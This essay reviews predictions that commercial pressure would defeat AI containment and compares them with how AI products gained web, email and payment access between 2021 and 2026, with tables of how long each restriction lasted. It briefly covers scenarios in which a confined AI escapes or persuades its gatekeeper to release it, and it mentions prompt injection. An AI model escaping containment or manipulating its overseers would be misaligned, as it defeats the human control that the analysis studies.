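# Predictions that commercial and competitive pressure would defeat AI containment, and how they turned out

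## What was predicted, and what would count as being right

AI containment, also called boxing or confinement, means cutting an AI system off from the outside world except through a few channels that people control. Writers on advanced AI have discussed it as a safety measure since at least the early 1990s, reasoning that a machine with one guarded terminal has fewer ways to do harm than one with an internet connection. Several of them also predicted that containment would not last. Some thought a clever enough machine would get past its guards. Others thought developers would connect their systems to the outside world themselves, because a connected system is worth more to them than an isolated one and because their competitors would be doing the same.

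### One route planner, four arrangements

A contained program for planning car journeys might run in a locked room on a computer with no network connection. Staff would bring in the map data on a disk, a single screen would show the output, and a gatekeeper would decide whether the program ever got another communication channel. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes the general task as restricting an AGI to an environment from which it cannot communicate without authorization. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains.) Containment comes in degrees, and Yampolskiy's scale runs from unrestricted communication to none at all. A completely sealed system would be of little use, because its owners could not even observe what it was doing.

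*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". As an oracle, the route planner answers questions such as "What is the quickest way to the airport?" but doesn't book or steer anything.

The term "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, objecting among other things that its staff had overlooked tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one for the driver to use, change or ignore. The passage, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes two steps. The program first calculates which action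 would score highest on some measure, given a fixed body of data. It then summarises the calculation for a person, including the alternatives and the likely consequences.

An agent has the same first step and a different second one: it carries out the action. The route planner now drives the car.

An oracle and a tool look much alike from the outside, since in both cases a person decides what to do with the output. Karnofsky distinguished them by how they work inside. The oracles in the literature of the time had goals of their own, and their keepers hoped to hold them in check, whereas a tool in Karnofsky's sense has no goals to restrain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the criticised institute, doubted that this difference would hold up if someone tried to state it mathematically. The difference matters less to the question of commercial pressure, because that pressure affects whether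 a person continues to decide how the output is used.

The same route-finding code could also sit inside all four of these arrangements, so they are not separate technologies. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a developer can turn essentially any type of AGI into an oracle by constraining its interaction with the world. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that an owner can turn any oracle into a freely acting system relatively easily. If both conversions are that easy, which arrangement a system ends up in depends much more on its owner's incentives than on its engineering.

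Connection is which channels a system has, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving each step. Developers can change one without the other, and often have. For example, a car with a live data link that asks permission before every turn is connected but has little autonomy, while a car that drives itself around a fenced test track has plenty of autonomy but almost no connection.

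### The prediction and its main texts

The prediction is that once AI systems are capable enough to be worth containing, the companies and governments that build them will deliberately connect them to the world, because a sealed system cannot do most of the work people want done. They will come to see human approval of each action as a delay and an expense, and will stop requiring it. Developers who would prefer to hold back will lose ground to those who don't, and will follow them. Even if most developers do hold back, there will be many of them, and one that doesn't will be enough to defeat containment, so no restriction will hold for long.

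No single author put all of this in one place. The main texts, including the chief one on the other side, are these:

- 1993: Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that confining a superhuman machine is impractical and that competition would favour versions without strict built-in rules.
- May 2012: Karnofsky argued the contrary case, that tools which leave every action to a person should be the default picture of future AI.
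- 2012: Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered that most software already acts without asking, because human advice usually costs more than it is worth.
- 2013 to 2015: Sotala and Yampolskiy, in a survey that went from technical report to journal article, argued that the owners of oracles would feel many temptations to turn them into agents.
- 2016: Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, separated deliberate release from escape and listed the motives for it.
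- 2016: Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agents would beat tools both commercially and in intelligence.

Some of these authors still saw value in containment. Sotala and Yampolskiy placed confinement and oracles among the most promising proposals for the medium term, and suggested developing off-the-shelf confinement software that would be cheap and easy to use. But they argued that many people would have an incentive not to use it.

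### Two predictions that resemble it

The commercial prediction is that owners will connect an AI because it sells better that way, even if it is no more capable than a satnav. The better-known worry is that an AI will get out of containment through its own abilities. Vinge compared a confined superhuman mind to a person whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Given years of its own time, he argued, such a mind would surely find a way out. The AI-box experiment, a role-play in which someone playing the AI tries to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it, concerns the same worry. So does *Tools want to become agents*, although its title sounds commercial. It argues that a tool AI, asked for the best plan to reach some goal, would tend to recommend one that used the AI itself as an agent.

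Sotala made the separation explicit by sorting the ways a contained AI might become free to act. It might escape. Its owners might release it for profit or under competitive pressure, because they think it is ethical to do so, because they are confident it is safe, or because they are desperate. Or it might stay contained but end up in control anyway, once people stop checking its advice. The commercial prediction covers only release for profit or under competitive pressure. The other motives matter mainly as other possible explanations for a release.

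Predicting connection is also separate from predicting catastrophe. Readers tend to treat the two as one claim because most of the people who predicted connection did so while arguing that advanced AI could be disastrous. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still hold both. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that laboratories are making AI agentic because it "makes business sense" and because users want it. They could be right about that even if the book's title is wrong. A record of web browsing tools and email permissions is good evidence about what developers do under commercial pressure, but weak evidence about whether a far more capable system would kill anyone.

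### Six claims

Some parts of the prediction could be right and others wrong. A company with no rivals might still connect its system to make money, and in that case the system's usefulness, rather than rivalry, would explain the outcome.

1. Developers will connect their systems. This has content only for systems capable enough that somebody had a reason to contain them. Sotala observed in 2016 that many AI systems already had a direct internet connection and that researchers used no confinement safeguards, reasonably believing that nothing they had built came near general intelligence. The claim would be false if the leading models of the 2020s had stayed behind a text box.

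2. They will do so because isolation costs usefulness. Sotala and Yampolskiy put this mildly: a free-acting system could serve its creators more effectively, which reduces the probability that everyone adopts constraints. It fails if connected systems turned out to be no more useful than isolated ones, or if developers connected them for some unrelated reason.

3. They will drop step-by-step human approval. Military writers describe the expected path as one from a person "in the loop", who must order each action, to a person "on the loop", who watches and can interfere. A system administrator in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described the same path in everyday office automation: write something that answers a question, and once it answers reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. (The administrator added that it had taken many errors to learn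 how to do this safely, and that surprises still happened.) The claim fails if people go on approving each consequential action. Approval that people give without reading is an awkward middle case.

4. Rivalry will force cautious developers to follow. Several companies releasing similar products within a few months does not establish this, since they may all have wanted to. Better evidence would be a developer that held back, gave safety as the reason, and then moved after a competitor did. Sotala also expected startups to feel the incentive more than established companies, which have more to lose from a malfunction, and that ordering could easily have come out the other way round.

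5. At least one actor will connect a system whatever the others do. With enough developers in the world this is close to guaranteed, and a lone hobbyist with a weak model would satisfy it. It becomes interesting only when the system in question is near the best available. Nor is it a law of nature that people build whatever they can. When one commenter on Karnofsky's objection asserted something like that, another pointed out that nobody appears to have built a cobalt bomb. The same objector granted, though, that such weapons need massive infrastructure and political will, while an AI agent would need only know-how once computers were powerful enough. So the claim leans on how cheap capable systems are to build and copy.

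6. No restriction will last. One durable restriction, kept at a real commercial cost, is enough to refute this. Vinge comes nearest to asserting it. Gwern does not go that far, and concedes that legal regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", while insisting that the pressure will always be there. A lasting restriction would therefore count against the popular version of the prediction and leave Gwern's version standing.

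### What earns credit

A forecaster deserves credit for a claim if it was published before the event, it could have turned out to be wrong, informed people expected otherwise, and the event happened for the reason the forecaster gave.

Timing is a problem for Gwern's essay, which dates from 2016 but which he has kept revising. The current text discusses GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A passage in the essay counts as a forecast only if it appeared in a version older than what it forecasts. The Yudkowsky and Soares supplement gets no credit for timing, because they wrote it when AI agents were already on sale.

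The six claims differ a lot in how easily they could fail. The claim that at least one actor will connect a system could hardly have failed, so a success there counts for little. A success would count for a great deal on the claim that no restriction will last, because that claim could fail very easily.

Informed dissent was narrower than the 2012 quarrel suggests. Karnofsky, the most obvious dissenter, wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". But Google Maps is hardly an isolated program, and Karnofsky was willing to let a tool AI fetch extra data through a predetermined set of safe actions, and even to let programmers remove particular steps of human review once those steps had proved themselves. Karnofsky also accepted that somebody might launch an agent in a race for power, but thought that person would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety and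 should be stopped by security measures. The disagreement was therefore about whether the ordinary, respectable course of AI development would leave the action to a person. Vinge names another dissenter, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, who held that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine and use their results. Drexler was disputing whether the machines would escape, which is a separate question from whether anyone would want to pay for effective confinement.

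The hardest condition to check is whether commercial or competitive pressure caused a company to loosen containment. If a company gives its model a web browser because its staff have tested the model and believe it harmless, the outcome matches the prediction, but the motive is confidence in the AI's safety, which Sotala listed separately. In real companies the two motives will usually be mixed, and a company under pressure to ship has a reason to find its own tests reassuring. What developers wrote at the time, who moved first, and what they gave up by waiting are better evidence of motive than the release itself.

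Today's systems may also be the wrong test. Vinge was writing about superhuman minds, not language models that do tasks such as ordering groceries. Sotala gave better grounds for an early test, predicting that the pressures would probably first appear while AI was still comfortably narrow and would intensify as it became more general. Yudkowsky's examples also came from existing software, such as trading programs and stability control in cars.

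### The missing dates

Almost nobody predicted when containment would fail. Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030, but for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that oracles were unlikely to remain pure oracles "for long", but didn't give a number. How quickly developers connected their systems can therefore be measured, but there are hardly any predicted dates to compare it with. The texts would be consistent with a gap of either two months or ten years between a model's release and its first web browser.

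A partial exception is *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a forum discussion from about 2023. One participant judged both sides of the 2012 debate fairly wrong, because AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Another thought the agent side was plainly winning, but would admit to being "very wrong" if two conditions held after five more years, in about 2028. The most advanced systems would still have to be basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without humans in the loop or to learn as they went, and nobody could have coordinated to slow agents down.

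## How fast and how openly AI systems were connected, 2021 to 2026

The time between a language model's release and its first web browser shrank quickly after 2020, and access to those browsers widened. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020 and presented a web-browsing research prototype 18 months later. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022 and got a browser 113 days later, in March 2023, but users had to join a waiting list. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, anyone with an ordinary paid ChatGPT subscription could have it search the web and run code from the first day.

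Browser access was only the first step. Developers usually restricted a system when they first connected it, for example by barring it from filling in forms or blocking network access for the code it ran, and relaxed those restrictions later.

| Launch | System | What it could reach | Limits at launch | Who could use it | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Dec 2021 | WebGPT (OpenAI) | The live web, through a text browser | Read-only browsing | OpenAI's researchers and contractors | ChatGPT browser, March 2023 |
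| 23 Mar 2023 | ChatGPT browser plugin | Web pages | Read-only browsing | Some paying users, from a waitlist | All Plus subscribers from May 2023; form-filling in Operator, January 2025 |
| 23 Mar 2023 | ChatGPT code interpreter | A Python sandbox and uploaded files | No internet access | Same waitlist | Package installs and file downloads by January 2026 |
| 23 Mar 2023 | Third-party ChatGPT plugins | Outside services, including users' accounts through Zapier | Actions only at the user's explicit request | Same waitlist | Later tools replaced plugins |
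| 22 Oct 2024 | Claude computer use (Anthropic) | Any program on a computer the customer supplies | Safety advice, mostly left to the customer | Any programmer using Anthropic's API | Browser extension, August 2025 |
| 25 Nov 2024 | Model Context Protocol (Anthropic) | Any tool or data source with a matching adapter | Human approval recommended | Anyone | OpenAI adopted it in March 2025 |
| 23 Jan 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Websites, including forms and orders | No banking or job applications; user input at critical points | US subscribers paying $200 a month | Became part of ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
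| 16 May 2025 | Codex in the cloud (OpenAI) | A copy of the user's code | No internet while working | Pro, Team and Enterprise customers | Optional internet, 3 June 2025 |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Its own computer, websites and connected apps | Confirmation prompts; supervision of sensitive tasks | Paying users outside the EEA and Switzerland | Dots, September 2026 |
| 8 Sept 2026 | Muse (Meta) | Email, calendars, shopping and other apps | A separate program checks outgoing actions | US adults | – |
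| 29 Sept 2026 | Dots (OpenAI) | The web, email, connected apps and purchases | User-set rules; a separate check before acting | Subscribers paying $100 a month | Payments by card, 13 November; $20 subscribers and Europe, 2 December |

### From reading pages to filling in forms

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to answer questions with a text-only browser. It could send search queries, follow links and scroll. Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot 2 had searched the internet a few months earlier, so WebGPT was not the first language model online, but people who had followed the containment debate noticed it.

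WebGPT's browser was read-only. It could send GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages, but could not submit forms. By convention, GET requests change nothing on a website, but many sites break this convention, and following a link on them can log a user out or delete a file. The requested web address can also carry information to whoever runs the site. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that search queries and links could have side effects. It judged GPT-3 nowhere near capable enough to exploit them dangerously, but said the risk would grow with more capable models. That reasoning is closer to one of the motives Sotala listed, confidence in the system's safety, than to profit. WebGPT was not for sale, so it is weak evidence about commercial pressure.

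ChatGPT plugins are much better evidence. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT plugins*, noted the launch on 23 March 2023 and thought the feature could "obsolete—or launch—a thousand startups". OpenAI's announcement, also titled *ChatGPT plugins*, described two of the company's own tools and a dozen from partners. One of OpenAI's tools was a browser, again restricted to GET requests. OpenAI wrote that this restriction kept the browser away from transactions such as submitting forms, and that it "reduces (but does not eliminate)" some risks. The other was a code interpreter, which let ChatGPT write and run Python programs on a walled-off machine. Network controls stopped those programs from reaching the internet, which OpenAI admitted made the tool less useful.

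Both restrictions applied only to individual tools. The same waitlist also gave access that day to partners' plugins, including one from Zapier, which links thousands of other apps, such as Gmail. A user could therefore have a browser that couldn't submit a form alongside a plugin that could act in the user's own accounts, so ChatGPT as a whole was not limited to read-only access even on the first day. OpenAI's own testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent email or carry out prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. OpenAI said it used those findings to restrict what plugins did and to decide how gradually to release them.

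The gradual release was fairly quick. OpenAI began extending browsing and plugins to all Plus subscribers on 12 May 2023, 50 days after the announcement. On 3 July OpenAI switched browsing off because users could get it to reproduce the full text of pages, which was a problem for publishers, and it restored the feature on 27 September. The 86-day pause is a small counterexample to the idea that connection only ever increases, although it was prompted by copyright concerns rather than fear of what the model might do.

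The next step was to let a model operate software made for people. Anthropic released a test version of "computer use" on 22 October 2024. Its model Claude received screenshots and sent back mouse movements and keystrokes, so it could use nearly any program a person could. Anthropic advised customers to run it on a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files), keep passwords away from it and allow only approved websites, but customers could ignore this advice. When Anthropic brought a similar ability to a browser extension for ordinary subscribers in August 2025, it started with only 1,000 of them, a much narrower release than the one ten months before.

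OpenAI's Operator followed on 23 January 2025, running a browser on OpenAI's computers in which it could click, type and place orders. According to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*, OpenAI had trained it to ask for the user's input at critical points, such as entering a password. Google and Microsoft were also keeping their agents in preview at the time. Sherwood News reported that users could approve any action before Operator carried it out, and that OpenAI prohibited banking and job applications. It also expected users to spend longer supervising the agent than doing the task themselves. OpenAI released Operator even though an agent this limited does little to show that agents work better than tools.

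In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with code execution and connections to other apps. The launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), included planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients among its sample requests. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reports that the agent asked for confirmation before certain actions, required active supervision for sensitive tasks, and limited $20 subscribers to 40 messages a month. Those subscribers got access within days of the launch, whereas after Operator's release they had waited almost six months for anything comparable.

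### A common standard for attaching tools

Until late 2024, connecting a model to a new service usually meant writing code for that pair. Connecting ten AI applications to a hundred services could require a thousand separate connections. OpenAI predicted in its plugins announcement that open standards would emerge to solve this, and it was working on one, but a rival's standard caught on instead.

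Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024. Whoever runs a service writes one adapter, called a server, which lists what the service can do and how to request it. Any AI application that supports the protocol can read the list, pass it to its model and send the model's requests back to the server. Connecting 10 applications to 100 services then takes about 110 pieces of software instead of 1,000 separate connections. A server's actions may be harmless, like looking up a document, or consequential, like changing a database.

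MCP's specification says that a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool request. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, and Anthropic has no practical way to enforce it on other people's software. MCP therefore has no binding launch restriction whose duration could be measured. It removed an obstacle that had slowed the connection of AI systems to other software, which early writers hardly discussed. They wrote about an owner deciding whether to release one machine, but with MCP, thousands of people who had never built a model decided to make their own services reachable by all models.

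On 26 March 2025, four months after MCP was published, OpenAI said it would support the protocol, and Google said the same in April. When Anthropic handed MCP to a foundation in December 2025, it counted more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the main software kits. These figures can't be converted into a number of users or AI actions, partly because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, but they show that the standard had become common within about a year.

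In June 2025, OpenAI let some ChatGPT customers connect custom MCP servers, but only to search for and fetch documents. About three months later, in September, it added a developer mode in which servers could also make changes, and warned that the feature was powerful but dangerous.

### Codex and the 18-day restriction

Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, had the shortest interval in the record. OpenAI launched the cloud version on 16 May 2025, and it worked on a copy of the user's code in a sandbox. The user could have supporting software installed beforehand, but OpenAI cut the internet connection while the agent worked.

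On 3 June, 18 days later, OpenAI let users turn on Codex's internet connection, which stayed off by default. They could choose which sites the agent could contact and which kinds of request it could send, so a cautious user could permit only GET requests. OpenAI warned that prompt injection could lead the agent to leak code or passwords. On the same day, it opened Codex to users on the cheaper Plus plan.

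Codex is the clearest case available, because the product, the company and the restriction stayed the same and only the rule changed. It also shows what "lifting" a restriction usually meant in these years. OpenAI kept the network-free sandbox as the default but let customers turn internet access on. This supports the prediction that developers would connect their systems. It is less clear whether it supports the popular version, in which no restriction lasts, because a default that most people never change can still restrict most use. Knowing how many Codex users left internet access off would settle this, but no such figure appears to be public.

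OpenAI kept ChatGPT's original code sandbox mostly closed for 34 months after its launch, though it opened another sandbox in under three weeks. In January 2026, Willison found that the original sandbox could now install software packages and download files from the web. Even then, installations went through a special relay, and programs running in the sandbox still couldn't contact the internet freely. Programmers constantly need outside packages and services, while someone who wants a chart from a spreadsheet usually doesn't. That probably explains more of the difference than any change in OpenAI's general attitude to risk.

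### Agents with email and purchases

The personal agents of 2026 went further than their predecessors mainly by continuing to work when nobody was giving them instructions. Meta's Muse came first, on 8 September. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, reported that US adults could use it through its own app or WhatsApp, and that it could send email, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. Meta's press release, *Introducing Muse*, advertised it as an agent rather than an oracle: "It doesn't just answer questions, it actually does the work."

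Meta still built containment into Muse. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes how each user gets a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with the agent running in a sealed compartment inside it. The agent never receives the user's real passwords. Everything it sends to the outside world passes through a program called Sentinel, which it can't override, and separate models check for prompt injections. Muse can also write its own connections to services that Meta never set up. According to *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026), Muse makes a plan and carries it out once the user has authorised it, while Sentinel checks for anything the user hasn't approved.

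Muse runs in a confined environment with controlled access to the user's inbox. Sotala and Yampolskiy had hoped that cheap confinement software would make containment easier to adopt. Meta used a good deal of this software to make a connected agent safe enough to sell.

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September, three weeks after Muse. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that they could browse, send email or make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opened to them. OpenAI moved them from the $100 plan to the $20 plan on 2 December, after 64 days. It said it had spent the time making Dots more reliable with the help of its most eager customers. But a month earlier, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business had told Forlini's magazine that a wider release depended on making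 Dots cheaper to run, so the delay reflected computing costs at least as much as caution. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes how the same release extended Dots to the EEA, the UK and Switzerland and switched them on by default for large corporate customers. OpenAI does not appear to have published a user count.

Approval of an AI system's actions came to depend partly on settings. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), published the day dots launched, says that users define what a dot can do on its own, and describes custom rules and a separate check before the dot acts. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that a user or an employer can set defaults for reading and acting before connecting a particular app.

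Approval for card payments was stricter in late 2026 than in early 2025, even as dots gained freedom elsewhere. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November, lets a dot pay with a saved card. According to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), the user first reviews the merchant, the items and the total, then authorises the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. This step doesn't depend on the model asking for approval. Operator had asked for input because OpenAI trained it to, and trained behaviour can fail.

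### How long each restriction lasted

| Restriction | Start | Loosened | Lifetime | Same product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only browsing, until form-filling | 23 Mar 2023, ChatGPT browser | 23 Jan 2025, Operator | 672 days | No |
| No internet in the code sandbox, until packages and downloads | 23 Mar 2023, ChatGPT | By 26 Jan 2026, ChatGPT | At most 1,040 days | Yes, but only partly loosened |
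| No internet in the code sandbox, until optional access | 16 May 2025, Codex | 3 June 2025, Codex | 18 days | Yes |
| Read-only custom MCP servers, until changes allowed | June 2025, ChatGPT | September 2025, ChatGPT | About 3 months | Yes |
| Approval at critical points, until user-set rules | 23 Jan 2025, Operator | 29 Sept 2026, Dots | 614 days | No |
| Approval of commands, until an option to skip it | 24 Feb 2025, Claude Code | By 18 Apr 2025, Claude Code | At most 53 days | Yes |
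| Approval of each card payment | 13 Nov 2026, ChatGPT Wallet | Still in force on 5 Dec 2026 | 22 days so far | n/a |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks before running commands or changing files. In an April 2025 guide, Anthropic described a setting that skips these questions and recommended using it only in a sandbox without internet access. The guide was published 53 days after Claude Code's release, but the setting may have existed earlier, so 53 days is an upper limit on how long it took to appear.

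The length of the read-only browsing period depends heavily on the endpoints chosen. It lasted 1,134 days if measured from WebGPT, rather than the ChatGPT browser, to Operator. Measured from the plugins launch to Anthropic's computer use, rather than Operator, it lasted 579 days, but that compares products from two companies. If Zapier counts as the end of read-only access, the period lasted zero days.

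The recorded intervals got shorter, but this may not mean that restrictions were being loosened sooner. The two restrictions from 2023 lasted about two and three years, while three of the four from 2025 that have ended lasted three months or less. The comparison leaves out restrictions still in force, and one that began in 2025 could only have been loosened by December 2026 if it lasted less than two years. This lowers the recent figures even if nothing has changed. The short intervals also come from tools for programmers and developers, who tend to want more access and to understand the risks better than most people. Consumer approvals that began in the same year took 614 days to become adjustable.

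Only six intervals are complete, all from two companies, and only four compare a product with itself. They show that developers could lift a restriction within weeks when customers wanted it lifted, but they aren't enough to estimate a trend. The gap between a model's release and its first web access is firmer evidence of acceleration, even though it rests on only three cases, because it has fallen to zero.

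### Connection as a product announcement

Speed and openness are separate measurements. In this record, companies announced connection as a feature and usually discussed the risks in the same post or in another that day. OpenAI's announcement of plugins included its testers' findings about fraudulent email. In an account of Muse's security published on launch day, Sheasha conceded that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" and announced that the public could earn up to $300,000 for reporting security problems.

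Some early texts fit this openness well. In Sotala's and Gwern's arguments, owners release their systems to make money, which doesn't require secrecy, and nobody had needed to smuggle out Yudkowsky's trading programs.

Other texts imagined an AI getting out secretly or by accident. In the AI-box experiment, one gatekeeper gives in during a private conversation, and Vinge's confined mind gets out against its keepers' wishes. Karnofsky expected that anyone who launched an agent in a race for power would be defying conventional wisdom. By 2025, launching agents was normal practice, and security teams were helping to build them.

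Karnofsky was more accurate about how the change would happen. His idea of dropping steps of human review one at a time is closer than anything in the other texts to the waitlists, previews and adjustable permissions that companies used. None of these texts seems to have anticipated that a company would, on the day it put a product on sale, publish a list of the ways the product could go wrong.

The openness had limits. Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026) reported that Meta went ahead despite internal concerns that Muse mismanaged its access to sensitive personal data. A company's own risk note includes only some of what its staff know. By Sheasha's account, Meta's employees had been using Muse since early 2026, before the public launch. They had given it access to their inboxes and calendars and let it run a command line unattended, which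 "didn't always work out as planned". The public learned of this months later, in a post whose main purpose was to introduce the product. Connections made inside companies are much harder to date than product launches, so a record of launches will tend to put the first connection too late.

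## Why an isolated AI is worth less to its developer

The simplest argument that containment would fail is that an AI system is valuable to its owner because of what it changes outside itself, and containment limits what it can change. Companies expected customers to want web access and email permissions for the same reason, so they announced them as features.

### The argument in four steps

1. An AI system has value only through its effects, such as an answer that somebody reads or a parcel that arrives.
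2. Every effect needs a channel, which might be a screen, a network connection or a person who follows the system's advice.
3. Closing a channel for safety also blocks the useful effects that would have gone through it.
4. Whoever pays for the system therefore has a reason to want the channel open.

The first two steps are close to true by definition, so the argument depends on how much value a closed channel would have provided, which is sometimes very little. A chatbot that can't send email can still write one for its user to paste into a message, so the user loses only half a minute. An open channel can also cause losses, such as leaked passwords or fraudulent purchases, so closing it may save the owner money. The fourth step gives the owner a reason to open the channel, but the owner still has to weigh that reason against the drawbacks. The owner will consider harm to other people only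 if the law, customers or conscience provides a reason to.

The philosopher David Chalmers described an extreme case of isolation, a "leakproof" virtual world in which researchers would study an AI before deciding whether to release it. In a passage that Sotala and Yampolskiy quote, he pointed out that the AI must have some effect on people to be useful or even interesting: "At a minimum, we must be able to observe it." Observing it lets information out, so the world is no longer leakproof. This is true even if the researchers have no commercial motive and only want to find out whether the AI is safe. Restricting the information that goes in also makes the AI less useful. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that an AI unaware of human beings would be less likely to manipulate them but could do far fewer kinds of work.

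Sotala and Yampolskiy's own claim is milder. They expected some developers to refuse outside constraints because a free-acting system would serve its creators better. That can be true even if a constrained system is also valuable, and their survey includes an example of one that would be. Yampolskiy proposed limiting an AI to "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without it. For example, a researcher with two possible cancer treatments might ask which to pursue first. The AI would only save the researcher time, but that would be very valuable in cancer research.

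Yudkowsky and Soares make the bluntest version of this argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, another page of their book's online supplement. They imagine burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. Such an AI, they write, is "safe, but useless", and giving it enough influence to be useful gives up the safety. They then suppose that it may talk to only one person, Alice, who builds the inventions it describes without fully understanding them. In their view, Alice has become the AI's arms and legs. They also make the milder claim that AIs with access to email and the web "can generate more profit".

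The argument has a strong form, that an isolated AI is useless, and a weak form, that it is less useful than a connected one. The strong form is true of the computers under the concrete, but no developer planned to sell such a system. The containment proposals that people took seriously left at least one guarded text channel open. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think such a channel is useless, since the story about Alice depends on how much can pass through it. Still, it is easy to apply "safe but useless" to any AI behind a text box, and that version of the strong form can be tested.

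### ChatGPT without the web

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview, saying that it wanted users' feedback. The chatbot was close to an oracle, since it could only exchange text with the user. OpenAI told users in a help page, *What is ChatGPT?*, that it "is not connected to the internet" and knew little about events after 2021.

ChatGPT reached a million users within five days of its launch, according to Fortune (2023). The investment bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years, according to Sensor Tower data cited in Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT sets record for fastest growing user base* (2023). An average of 13 million people a day visited ChatGPT in January, more than twice as many as in December. This growth came before OpenAI announced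 a browser for ChatGPT in late March.

UBS was relying on an outside firm's traffic data, and many of those visitors were probably just curious about a free novelty. *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps* (Brady, 2023) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 6 November 2023 that 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Curiosity is a harder explanation to apply to that figure. Most of these people presumably used the free version, which still had no web access. When OpenAI brought browsing back that September, it offered it only to Plus and Enterprise customers, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Will Finally Be Able To Access Real-Time Data Online* (2023). The free version went about 18 months without the web, until about the end of May 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI upgrades free ChatGPT with internet access and more* reported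 that free users then got both web access and data analysis.

The strong form is therefore false for an AI with a text channel. People returned to this version every week, so they must have found it useful, although OpenAI was giving it away and its popularity doesn't show that it was profitable.

Only OpenAI's own app was isolated, which complicates the case. Programmers could use the company's models in their own software and connect that software to whatever they liked. According to OpenAI, many were already experimenting with something like plugins before it released any, and users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT launched. An isolated chatbot could be hugely popular even while many of its users wanted it connected, as one would expect from the weak form.

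### The same model with and without tools

Giving a model the same test with and without tools is one way to estimate how much isolation limits it. Developers have done this with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge.

In its *System Card*, published in April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model to date. The web page *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the model scored 56.8% on the exam by reasoning alone and 64.7% with tools that included web search, fetching web pages and running code. If Anthropic used all 2,500 questions, tools raised the number of correct answers from 1,420 to about 1,618, a gain of 14%, and removed a little under a fifth of the model's errors.

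Web access alone probably added less than 7.9 points, but the published scores don't show how much less. The model could also run code, which a contained model could do in a sandbox with no network access. In the run with tools, the model could also compress its earlier work and carry on, up to a total of three million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). If it had less room to work in the run without tools, some of the difference came from the extra thinking.

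Cheating could also inflate the gain, because people discuss the exam's questions online and a connected model might find the answers there. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions, used another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to check the transcripts for answers taken from such sources, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. When Anthropic (2026) improved its detection of cheating, it found three more cases in Claude Opus 4.6's results and lowered that model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. The cases it had missed therefore made little difference, though others may remain undetected.

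Two other models allow the same comparison. Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and the scores below come from a reader's summary of it on the forum Hacker News. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported the scores for its own model, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* collects them.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
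| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 points | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 points | 30% |

When neither model had tools, Mythos 5 scored 16.3 points higher than the DeepSeek model. But the DeepSeek model with tools scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 without them. If Anthropic had sold Mythos 5 only in isolation, the model would have lost its whole lead on this test.

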